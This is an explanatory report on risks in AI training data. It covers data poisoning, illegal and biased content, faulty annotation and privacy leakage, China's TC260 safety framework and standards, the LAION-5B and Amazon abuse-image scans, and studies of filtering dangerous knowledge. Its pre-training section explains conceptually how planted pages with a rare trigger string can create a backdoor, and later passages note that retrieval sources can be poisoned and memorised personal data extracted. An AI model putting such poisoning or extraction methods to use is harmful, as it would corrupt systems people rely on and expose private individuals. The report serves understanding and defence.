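# Data poisoning, improper content, annotation faults and data leakage in AI training: risks and controls

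## How training data reach a model

Training data are the text, images, code and other material from which an AI model learns. A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, learns first from trillions of words written by people and other models, and then from a much smaller collection of questions, answers and ratings prepared for the purpose. This material carries four risks: it can contain illegal, false or biased passages; someone can plant passages in it to change how the model behaves; the people or programs that label it can make mistakes; and private information in it can leak. China's AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised 2025), a non-binding document from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, lists these risks, and three national standards in force since 1 November 2025 set requirements for them that an inspector can test.

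The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) defines training data as everything that goes directly into a model's training. A web page is therefore training data if a developer trains a model on it, but not if a finished chatbot only looks it up while answering a question.

Suppose a woman posts her daily dose of a heart medicine on a health forum under her own name. An annotator, who prepares training examples for a developer, writes a sample answer to a question about the same medicine. The post and the answer reach the model at different stages of training, alongside very different data.

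### Collection

The post is most likely collected by a crawler, a program that visits web pages, saves a copy of each and follows the links it finds. Many developers download the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies part of the web every month and gives away the copies. Its November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler captured 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (roughly, websites) in two weeks that month. About 0.7 billion of those pages were at addresses it had never visited.

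The Standardization Administration of China lists four ways data can enter a training set: through open-source datasets, data that the developer collects or produces itself, commercial data, and what users type into a service. The woman's words could enter by any of these routes. For example, the forum's owner could sell its archive, a researcher could include her post in a free dataset, or she could describe her medicine to a chatbot.

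Datasets are also built from other datasets. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team took scientific papers from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another called RedPajama. The record of where data came from and what happened to them on the way is called their provenance, and it can be lost each time the data are copied. Models also write training text, called synthetic text, which makes this record longer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) in their pre-training data.

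Two of the four faults, improper content and data poisoning, can enter when data are collected. Improper content is illegal, harmful, false, biased or infringing material in training data, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. What counts as improper varies by jurisdiction. If someone misremembers a drug dose in an online post, for example, a crawler saves the mistake with the rest of the post. In data poisoning, someone deliberately adds or alters training data to change how the trained model behaves. A stranger who edits the dose in that post, hoping that a model will learn the wrong number, is poisoning the data, and the crawler cannot distinguish that edit from an honest correction.

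### Filtering and removal of duplicates

Most of what a crawler saves never reaches a model. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 Common Crawl archives, which run to the end of 2024, and reported how many documents remained after each step.

| Stage of the Olmo 3 web data | Documents left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 |
| After rules against spam, adult sites, odd lengths, repetition and text not in English | 38.8 |
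| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 |

Between the last two rows, the team scored every page for quality using a classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories. They had trained it on examples of good text, such as plain explanations and chatbot conversations, and examples of ordinary web text. Developers can then discard low-scoring pages and repeat high-scoring ones. In one example the team gives, the bottom 40 per cent of pages are removed and the top 5 per cent appear seven times. A clearly written post that gives the wrong dose of a medicine could score well, because the classifier learned to recognise a kind of writing and cannot check medical facts.

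Other filters look for particular hazards. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that blocks web domains known to be malicious and uses a model to find content its developers' policy prohibits. For a separate collection of academic PDF files, Ettinger and colleagues removed documents with sensitive personal information, using the rule of thumb that a document could stay if its author meant that type of document to be public. The rule keeps a research article that gives its author's name and employer but removes a bank statement with the same details. This filter removed 4.9 per cent of the files. The same rule would probably keep a forum post, even one that includes a person's name and medicine.

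People can look at only a small fraction of the training data. The complete Olmo 3 mix, which adds papers and code to the web pages, has 3.87 billion documents. Glancing at one per second without a break would take more than 120 years. Developers therefore rely on automatic filters and on spot checks, in which someone inspects a random sample to judge the whole. *K2-Horizon* describes a tool its developers wrote to pull up random documents for this purpose, and lists reading them among their most valuable practices.

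### Pre-training

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from very large collections of data. Recent open models were trained on trillions of tokens, the pieces into which text is split. Olmo 3 used 5.9 trillion, *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion, *JoyAI-LLM Flash* reports 20.7 trillion, and most of the K2-Horizon models used 22 trillion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports 32 and 33 trillion for its two models. These counts are only roughly comparable because each developer splits text differently. The Motif text, for example, would come to more than 15 trillion tokens under the other tokenization systems its developers compared.

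A model is essentially a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. The bigger DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion of them. During pre-training, the model receives text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next in the text. If the model gave that token a probability p, its error, or loss, is −log p. With natural logarithms, the loss is zero if the model was certain of the right token, about 0.7 if p was one half, and 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The training program calculates which way to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss slightly, adjusts them all, and moves on to the next batch of text. With batches of up to 94.4 million tokens, training the bigger DeepSeek model on 33 trillion tokens takes about 350,000 rounds of adjustment.

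Lowering this loss means making the training text more probable. A small calculation shows why changed data change the model. Imagine that "2+2=" occurs 1,000 times in the data, 990 times before "4" and 10 times before "5". The total loss at those places is

−(990 × log p(4) + 10 × log p(5)),

and it is smallest when the probabilities match the shares in the data, 99 per cent for "4" and 1 per cent for "5". Now someone adds 100 pages that contain "2+2=5". The wrong answer follows in 110 cases out of 1,100, and its best-fitting probability rises to 10 per cent. Nothing in the calculation refers to arithmetic.

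Real networks use the same parameters for many similar contexts rather than keeping a separate tally for every phrase. Training on many other sums therefore partly counteracts the bad one, but the shared parameters can also spread an error to questions that do not appear on the bad pages.

Suppose instead that the 100 added pages contain an odd string of characters that occurs nowhere else, followed each time by the same sentence. The best-fitting probability of that sentence after that string is then close to 100 per cent, however large the rest of the collection is. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. A person who never types the trigger sees an ordinary model. The arithmetic shows only that the rest of the data need not weaken the effect of the added pages. Experiments are needed to find out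 how many such pages a real network needs before it learns the pattern.

*K2-Horizon* uses similar reasoning to defend leaving errors in. It treats every token as a label for the text before it, so "2+2=5" is one wrong label among correct ones, and its developers did not check the answers in most of their synthetic data. It argues that throwing away every solution with a mistake would waste thousands of good tokens and make the data less varied. This is persuasive for scattered mistakes, which push the model in different directions and are each a small share of the data, but much less so for the kind of text a poisoner would write, such as a hundred pages that all make the same mistake after the same words.

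If many copies of the woman's post remain in the training data, each copy makes the model more likely to produce its exact wording. The model may store the post closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Memorisation is one cause of data leakage, the disclosure of training data or personal information through a model's outputs or through the systems and people that handle the data.

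### Annotation and fine-tuning

After pre-training, a model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question about heart medicine, it may respond with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. To make it answer questions, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, selected dataset that teaches particular tasks or behaviour. The simplest form of fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, applied to pairs of questions and good answers. Some developers add a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, often called mid-training, which continues pre-training on more carefully chosen text. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens.

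The annotator's sample answer enters the training data during annotation. Annotation, also called labelling, means adding labels, answers, ratings or rankings to data so that a model can learn from them. The Standardization Administration of China separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do a task, from safety annotation, which makes its responses safer. Its definition covers annotation by both people and machines. Machines now do much of this work. Classifiers sorted 7.75 billion web documents by quality, topic and format for K2-Horizon. Other models wrote the answers in most of the roughly 2.27 million fine-tuning examples used for the smaller of the Olmo 3 reasoning models.

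That is about one example for every 1,700 of the 3.87 billion pre-training documents. Each example has more influence than a pre-training document because it shows the model directly how to respond and is one of far fewer. Faulty annotation therefore does harm out of proportion to its volume. An annotator may misread milligrams as micrograms, or follow instructions that don't explain how to handle an unsafe question. When a model writes the answers, it passes on its own errors and habits. Ettinger and colleagues had to filter out answers in which the writing model identified itself as another developer's product. An annotator can also enter a wrong answer on purpose, in which case the faulty annotation is also poisoning.

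### Preference data and user conversations

Many prompts have no single right answer for a model to imitate, but people can still say which of several answers they prefer. Preference data are annotations that record these choices. Developers use them in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, a second model whose scores predict which answers annotators would prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, a method called reinforcement learning. The other, direct preference optimisation, does not use a reward model and instead raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

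If an annotator marks the worse answer as better, either method pushes the model towards that answer. A reward model can also spread a consistent mistake to answers that no annotator saw. For example, if annotators regularly prefer a confident tone to a correct dose, the reward model will score confident answers highly.

The largest Olmo 3 preference set for reasoning has 200,000 pairs of answers, and no human compared them. The team took each preferred answer from a strong model and each rejected one from a much weaker model, assuming the strong model's answer would usually be better. Reinforcement learning then used about 100,000 further prompts, many with answers that a program could check. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar shift. Learning from human preferences traditionally needed extensive human annotation to train a reward model, but DeepSeek had its model judge answers against written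 criteria, with only a minimal set of human annotations. Where developers work this way, a fault is less likely to be one annotator's mistake and more likely to lie in the criteria or the judging model, where it affects every example.

The prompts still come partly from the public. The same Olmo 3 fine-tuning set includes about 83,000 prompts from WildChat, a published collection of conversations between real users and a chatbot, and the preference set includes about another 41,000. A company with its own chatbot can likewise use its users' conversations to train its next model. Attackers can poison data gathered this way by submitting conversations or ratings written for that purpose. Private information can also leak well before training begins. People tell chatbots things they would not post on a forum, and what they type may be stored in logs and read by annotators. An unsecured database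 or a careless contractor can expose this information even if the trained model never reproduces it.

### Accident and attack, and the word *anquan*

A confused patient or a saboteur may have written a wrong drug dose that appears in the training data, and the loss is calculated the same way in either case. Accidental errors do not change in response to a filter, so a developer can estimate how many remain by measuring them in a sample. An attacker, however, can study the filter, write text that passes it, and use a trigger that no inspector would think to type. A low error rate in a spot check is therefore weak evidence that the data contain no attacks.

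The problems also harm different people. Poisoning and faulty annotation make the model behave badly, which harms the people who rely on its answers. Leakage harms the people described in the data. The woman on the forum suffers if a chatbot reveals her heart condition, even though the model is working well and the dose is right. Improper content can harm both groups, for instance when a model learns a falsehood about a living person from a defamatory page. The Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), a draft of another of the three standards, draws a related distinction between the safety of the data and the safety of the services built on them. It lists leakage, theft and poisoning among the risks.

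The *Basic Safety Requirements* list obscenity among the risks in training data, and elsewhere cover backdoors in models and leakage from the computers used for training. English-speaking readers may find it odd that one standard deals with all of these, but the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety, or protection from accidental harm, and security, or protection from deliberate harm. Translators have to pick one each time, and they do not always agree. The drafters' own English title for the document uses "security", while the translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University mostly uses "safety". "Data safety" in an English version of a Chinese standard may therefore refer to a pornographic image, a stolen file or a planted trigger.

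## The data risks and measures in China's AI safety framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists AI risks and measures against them for developers, companies, users and officials. The standards committee TC260 released version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) is a good place to start because it is short and ends with a table that pairs every risk with its measures.

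### Four risks from data

Version 1.0 separates risks inherent in the technology from risks that arise when people apply it. Section 3.1.2 lists four data risks, all in the inherent group.

Illegal collection and use includes developers gathering training data without consent, services collecting their users' conversations without consent, and any improper use of data or personal information. TC260 names no effect on the model for this risk. The people harmed are those whose data are taken.

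Improper content and poisoning share an entry. If training data are false, biased or infringing, or come from too narrow a range of sources, the model may produce illegal, malicious or extreme output. Attackers may also tamper with the data or inject errors. According to TC260, this interferes with the model's probability distribution and makes the model less accurate and reliable. Adding a hundred pages of "2+2=5" would have this effect. The description fits backdoors poorly, because a backdoor need not affect accuracy in ordinary use. Version 1.0 mentions backdoors in two other entries, on tampering with the model itself and on flaws in the software that developers use to build it, but neither entry connects them with training data.

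TC260 attributes faulty annotation to incomplete guidelines, incapable annotators and errors. It says faulty annotation biases training, amplifies discrimination, causes wrong outputs and weakens generalisation, which is a model's ability to handle cases unlike its training examples.

Version 1.0 lists four causes of data leakage: improper processing, unauthorised access, malicious attacks and "deceptive interactions". A deceptive interaction could be someone tricking a chatbot into revealing private information.

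### The measures, and how well they match

Section 4.1.2 gives six technical measures against these risks:

- (a) Follow the rules on data security and personal information at every step from collection to deletion, so that users keep their legal rights to control, to be informed and to choose.
- (b) Protect intellectual property when selecting training data and producing outputs.
- (c) Select training data strictly, to keep out sensitive data on fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.
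- (d) Where training data include sensitive personal information or "important data" (a Chinese legal category for data that could endanger national security or the public interest if they leaked), comply with the standards and regulations that protect them.
- (e) Use truthful, precise, objective and diverse data from legitimate sources, and promptly filter out data that are ineffective, wrong or biased.
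- (f) Follow the rules on cross-border data flows when offering AI services across borders, and export controls when supplying models abroad.

TC260 wrote these measures as aims, without tests for compliance. An inspector could not fail a dataset under measure (e), for example, because TC260 set no error rate, sample size or method of checking. In the matching governance measure, section 5.3, TC260 asks rule-makers to specify what data security and personal information protection require during model training, data labelling, use of the system and generation of output.

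The table at the end of version 1.0 matches the risks and measures as follows.

| Data risk | Technical measures | Governance measure |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal collection and use of data | (a) | 5.3 |
| Improper content and poisoning in training data | (b), (c), (d), (e), (f) | 5.3 |
| Unregulated training data annotation | (e) | 5.3 |
| Data leakage | (c), (d) | 5.3 |

The annotation row is the weakest. Its only technical measure is (e), on truthful and diverse data, which does not mention annotators. Filtering out wrong data could catch some of their errors, but it would not give them clearer instructions or stop a company from assigning drug questions to someone with no medical training.

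The measures listed against leakage are little better. Measure (c) keeps weapons data out of the training set, which prevents one kind of leak because a model can't leak data it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't protect the woman on the forum. Measure (d) might help her, because Chinese law treats medical information as sensitive, but it only calls for developers to follow rules that exist elsewhere. Measure (a), which covers the storage, transmission and deletion of data, would fit this row better than (c) does, but TC260 lists it only against illegal collection. Measure (c) seems to belong in the row on the use of AI to make weapons, but the table instead lists two other measures there, which limit what a service can do and trace its end users.

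The framework lists five measures for improper content and poisoning, but few of them address poisoning. Measure (b) covers infringement, (c) and (d) cover dangerous and private material, and (f) covers exports, which have no obvious connection with the risk. Measure (e), which filters out wrong data, comes closest, but none of the five includes a check for deliberate tampering.

Some measures missing from the table appear elsewhere in the same document, so a company that used the table as a checklist would miss several of the document's more useful measures. Under a measure on supply chains, developers should consider the security of their data sources, which is more relevant to poisoning than most of the poisoning row. Another measure is a safeguard on outputs that contain sensitive personal information. The guidelines for developers add encryption, procedures to prevent leaks, better sampling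 and testing of training data, and version control for datasets. Under the same guidelines, commercial products should be able to revert to an earlier version, which would help a developer who discovered poisoned data after release. None of these measures covers the skill of annotators.

### Versions 2.0 and 3.0

Version 2.0 kept the overall structure. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the main changes. TC260 added a category of "derivative" risks for wider effects such as job losses and energy use. It introduced five risk grades, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use a system and how intelligent it is. It also replaced the separate guidelines for developers, service providers and users with guidelines for each stage of a system's life.

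The three grading factors describe an application, not its training data. A wrong drug dose in the same dataset would presumably matter more in a hospital's AI assistant than in a video game. A developer can therefore use the grades to decide how much care to take, but not to judge whether a particular dataset is good enough.

Version 2.0 of the framework differs less from version 1.0 than two accounts suggest. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes version 2.0 as a shift from a static list of risks to governance over the full life cycle. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls version 1.0 a "declaration" and version 2.0 an "instruction manual". Version 1.0 already had two of the details that Geopolitechs lists as new: the ability to go back to an earlier version of a model, and advice to users not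 to enter sensitive data.

Version 2.0 still included poisoning and privacy leakage among its data risks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025). It also kept the instruction to exclude weapons data. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis, presents this instruction as a response to the risk that terrorists could learn about such weapons from an AI system, a risk that fits the instruction much better than leakage does.

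TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists seven data risks, up from four. It gives poisoning its own entry and defines it more broadly. Attackers may alter training data and so corrupt the model's parameters, or they may alter the knowledge bases, documents, web pages and stored memories that a finished system consults. Even a perfect filter on training data would not prevent the second kind of attack. Backdoors still appear in a different entry, on attacks against the model.

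Another new entry treats unclear sources as a risk in their own right. It covers cases where a developer has not recorded where its training data came from or made sure that the data are lawful. A third covers synthetic data. If developers add machine-written text to a training set without screening it, errors can accumulate, rare kinds of information can disappear, and in some cases someone may be able to work out the original data from the synthetic version.

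Version 3.0 also treats personal information more precisely. It combines illegal collection and leakage in one entry and explains that sensitive information from the training data can be hidden in a model's parameters. If the developer has not made the model "forget" this information, someone may extract it through an attack or a leading conversation. Version 1.0 mentioned deceptive conversations but not what the model might have stored. A separate entry covers inaccurate or incomplete statements about a person, which can do harm even if no data leaks. The entry on annotation has hardly changed and still lists incomplete rules, annotators' insufficient ability and errors as causes of faults.

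In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, the official Wang Zhiwei said that regular professional testing for contaminated training data was still lacking and urgently needed. Wang works at the data and technology centre of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. The centre helped to draft version 3.0 of the framework, according to the official announcement in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so the drafters themselves recognise this gap.

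### Authors and legal force

The CAC has guided the project, although the Framework is a technical document of TC260. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC, organised research institutes and companies to draft the text. Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei. Having AI developers help write the advice probably made it more practical, and may be one reason why the measures in version 1.0 are so general.

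A company does not break the law merely by ignoring the Framework. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a law firm's note, called version 1.0 non-binding, and version 3.0 has the same status. The Framework can still affect how officials treat a company. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, interviewed in *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网, compared it to a ruler that regulators can hold against a company's conduct. Wen also expects companies that follow the Framework voluntarily to earn more trust from customers.

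Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They expect China to turn its guidance into binding technical standards and other regulatory tools much faster.

### The three standards

TC260's work on training data has so far led to three national standards, which are more specific than the Framework but not mandatory. GB/T 45654 sets basic requirements for generative AI services, GB/T 45652 covers data for pre-training and fine-tuning, and GB/T 45674 covers annotation. "GB" stands for *guobiao* (national standard), and "T" means the standard is recommended. The Chinese authorities issued all three in April 2025, about six months before they took effect. Binding laws on data security and personal information also apply to the same companies.

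The annotation standard fills the most obvious gap in the Framework's table. The State Administration for Market Regulation's (SAMR) *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025) has chapters on annotation platforms, annotation rules, and annotators, including their training, task assignment and management. Incomplete rules and incapable annotators were two of the three causes that version 1.0 named without giving a specific measure.

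The draft standards came before the Framework. *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety*, both translated by Georgetown's CSET, are drafts from April 2024, five months before version 1.0 of the Framework came out. TC260 was evidently working on the Framework and the more detailed standards at the same time, and it may have said little about annotators in the Framework because it already had a draft standard about them.

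TC260's next steps show the link more clearly. Sheehan and Singer report that in January 2025 it published a draft plan of the current and future standards needed to carry out version 1.0. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on risk grades. Sheehan and Singer treat the domestic standards that the Framework has produced as evidence that its main audience is Chinese, even though TC260 also publishes it in English and the first version refers to China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The pre-training and annotation standards are weaker evidence for this, since the Framework can't have prompted drafts that already existed.

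The rules requested in section 5.3 in 2024 are also unfinished. In November 2026, a year after the three standards took effect, two scholars at Nankai University called for detailed rules on how companies collect, annotate, pass on and destroy training data (陈 and 王, 2026, *守住数据安全底线，推动人工智能有序发展*). They also wanted clear legal limits on scraping public web pages, and standards for judging the quality of a dataset and the credibility of its sources.

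### Chinese priorities

The Framework does not rank its risks, so outside readers have had to infer a ranking. Sheehan and Singer argue that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules, with privacy and discrimination as secondary concerns, and they do not expect this to change. The draft data standards support their view. CSET points out in its introduction to the annotation draft that "safety" there includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China negatively.

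The data section of version 1.0 is less explicit. It refers only to "illegal or harmful information" and leaves the definition of "illegal" to other documents, although a later section lists ideological security among the things that AI-generated content can threaten. The number of technical measures in the table, five for improper content and poisoning and two for leakage, is weak evidence of the same priorities, because one of the five concerns exports. Privacy may come second, but section 5.3 is entirely about data security and personal information, and TC260 has given privacy more attention over time. Version 3.0 describes the ways a model can harm someone's privacy or reputation in more detail than version 1.0 did.

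Version 3.0 also calls promoting AI innovation and development the foremost task, while taking risk prevention as its starting point and goal. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Chinese officials gave more weight to development than to risk, in both their statements and their actions. This may limit what the standards achieve. In the introduction to its translation of the Standardization Administration of China's services standard, the Georgetown centre doubted that officials could enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

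## Illegal, false and biased content in training data

Most improper content enters training data unintentionally. Crawlers copy whatever people have put on the web, including abusive posts, invented quotations, pirated books and photographs of crimes. In The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg report, David Rust-Smith of Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection tools, warned that anyone who collects enough of the internet will also collect images of child sexual abuse. Developers then spread this content when they copy one another's datasets.

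Pre-training makes a model more likely to produce its training text, so it sometimes repeats a bad passage and more often writes new text of the same kind. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) measured this in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by having it write 25 continuations of each unfinished piece of text and recording how toxic (abusive or hateful) the worst one was. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 3,000 of these prompts on small models trained on different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The continuations scored 31 out of 100 for toxicity when the training data contained no 4chan text, and 46 when 10 per cent of it came from 4chan.

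A model can learn bias from its training data even if every page is accurate. If nine out of ten stories about nurses use "she", the model that best fits those stories will also use "she" for nine out of ten nurses. A filter that checks one page at a time cannot remove this bias, because it comes from the proportions of the whole collection.

### LAION-5B

The best-documented case of illegal content concerns LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, with their captions. The non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl archives, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes a search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

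Thiel relied mainly on hashes, short codes computed from a file. Child protection groups keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so researchers can find matches without viewing the images. A cryptographic hash matches only an identical file, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, also matches a resized or slightly altered copy. To find images missing from the lists, Thiel searched for pictures that resembled the matches and ran classifiers over the data. Thiel found many hundreds of known images, and outside groups verified many of the new candidates.

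According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from many kinds of site, including mainstream social media. Fortune (2023) reported the Stanford group's view that the images had probably helped image generators produce harmful pictures, and that they compounded the abuse of victims who appeared several times. Thiel's count does not show how much the images changed any model's output. The harm to victims does not depend on that output, because each new copy of the dataset circulates the links again.

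LAION had filtered the data before release. Its leaders knew the data might include abuse images, according to 404 Media, which found their discussions in a public chat. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 but could not recall copies that others had downloaded.

In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Child protection groups in Britain and Canada supplied 16.2 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. LAION had computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. LAION (2024) reports 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 links that the Stanford study had validated as suspected abuse material. It calls this total an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. The bound applies only to images the partner groups knew about by July 2024, since unreported images have no hash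 on their lists.

LAION also filtered images by a classifier's estimate of the probability that they were unsafe. Most of the matched images scored above 0.99, but Thiel supplied hashes for 92 that scored below 0.95. For the main research version, LAION removed the roughly 65 million images that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their captions. For a stricter version, it lowered the threshold to 0.45, which removed 176 million images, including most pornography. About 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions remained, but the cleaning did not change models already trained on the old list. LAION concluded that the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own and urged other dataset builders to obtain hash lists.

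### Counting harmful content

Amazon's scan of its training data in 2025 shows that a large count of flagged items can be unreliable. The company compared billions of publicly available images and videos with hashes of known abuse material. It flagged 1,098,047 items, removed them before training and reported them to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for such reports. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of the items, and Amazon withdrew the rest of its reports.

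So 99.6 per cent of the alarms were false. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match. The rarity of illegal images matters just as much. Even if the company scanned only two billion items, it wrongly flagged only about one in 1,800. That error rate would be respectable if a tenth of the items were illegal, but nearly every alarm is false because the true figure is a few in a million.

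The false alarms did Amazon little harm as a developer, because a million images are a tiny part of billions, but they did more harm to others. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* notes that the Amazon reports contained no information about offenders or victims that anyone could act on. Because Amazon ticked the reporting form's single box for "Generative AI", newspapers and politicians took 380,000 reports from the first half of the year as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material, as Pfefferkorn complained in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* after the Bloomberg story appeared.

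Figures for other companies are also uncertain. In January 2026, an NCMEC official said these companies had together made a handful of reports from training data. Two months later, NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the total at more than 12,000.

Harmful text is far more common than illegal images. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) used a language model to label three million pages from Common Crawl and two popular datasets filtered from it, C4 and FineWeb.

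| Collection | Pages labelled toxic |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% |
| C4 | 2.11% |

Sexual content, at 2.2 per cent of pages, made up more than half of the toxic share in Common Crawl, followed by content about illegal activities at 0.82 per cent. The makers of C4 and FineWeb had screened for hateful and sexual keywords, which on these figures roughly halved the toxic share in one collection and barely changed it in the other. The labelling model makes mistakes, so the comparison between collections is more informative than the exact percentages.

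False and machine-written pages are harder to count than abusive ones. A labeller needs to know the truth to recognise a falsehood, and cannot tell from a page's fluency whether a person wrote it. The makers of K2-Horizon could count their synthetic tokens because they had commissioned them, but nobody keeps a record of which pages on the open web are machine-written.

### Keywords, classifiers and people

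Developers usually filter text in stages, starting with the test that needs the least computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one such filter in unusual detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and used published scientific text as a harmless stand-in for the most dangerous material.

Their first stage was a keyword search. A language model extracted technical terms from 24,453 papers on the subject, and a program searched every training document for them. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the total, passed at once. The rest could go to a classifier that distinguished worrying biology from ordinary biology. The team had trained it on 198,184 examples, some labelled by experts, and discarded documents that it scored above a chosen threshold. Running the classifier took less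 than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

Finally, people check the filter by reading a sample of documents. The sample they choose determines which of the filter's two kinds of error they can find. A false positive is a good document that the filter removes, such as a sex education page with several words from an obscenity list. A false negative is a bad document that the filter keeps, such as an insult that uses only polite words. Reading removed documents reveals only false positives. Reviewers have to read kept documents to find false negatives, which may be very rare among them.

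Lowering the threshold catches more bad documents but also discards more good ones. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. For most of their training data, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained two or more listed terms, 8.42 per cent of the total. The discarded documents could include many useful pages on medicine.

A filter can also do well in tests and fail on real data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study for the AI company Anthropic, compared six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on examples written by language models. A large model given written instructions did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of alarms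 that are correct with the share of bad documents caught, and 1 is perfect.) But when the team used it to double-check a smaller classifier's choices on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter, and the small classifier worked better alone. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the invented examples.

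### Removing knowledge before training

Researchers test whether filtering changes a model by training one version on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, keeping everything else the same. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, but found that a model could get 46 per cent right just by picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives.

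On that second test the filtered models did no better than chance, but they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. When the team tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of the removed kind of text, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps, because they tend to suppress knowledge that the model still has.

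This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone with the equipment to run 100 training steps could run 10,000 without much difficulty. They think good training text would be harder to obtain, since the harmless stand-in and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They answered well when given a scientific abstract that contained the answer, so a search tool could undo much of the benefit of filtering. Another technique, which scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous text, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. Adding deliberately false biology to the training data produced no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

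Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on questions about weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 points out of 8.7). They found no significant loss in general knowledge, prose, code or ordinary science. Stricter thresholds mainly reduced performance in chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the target.

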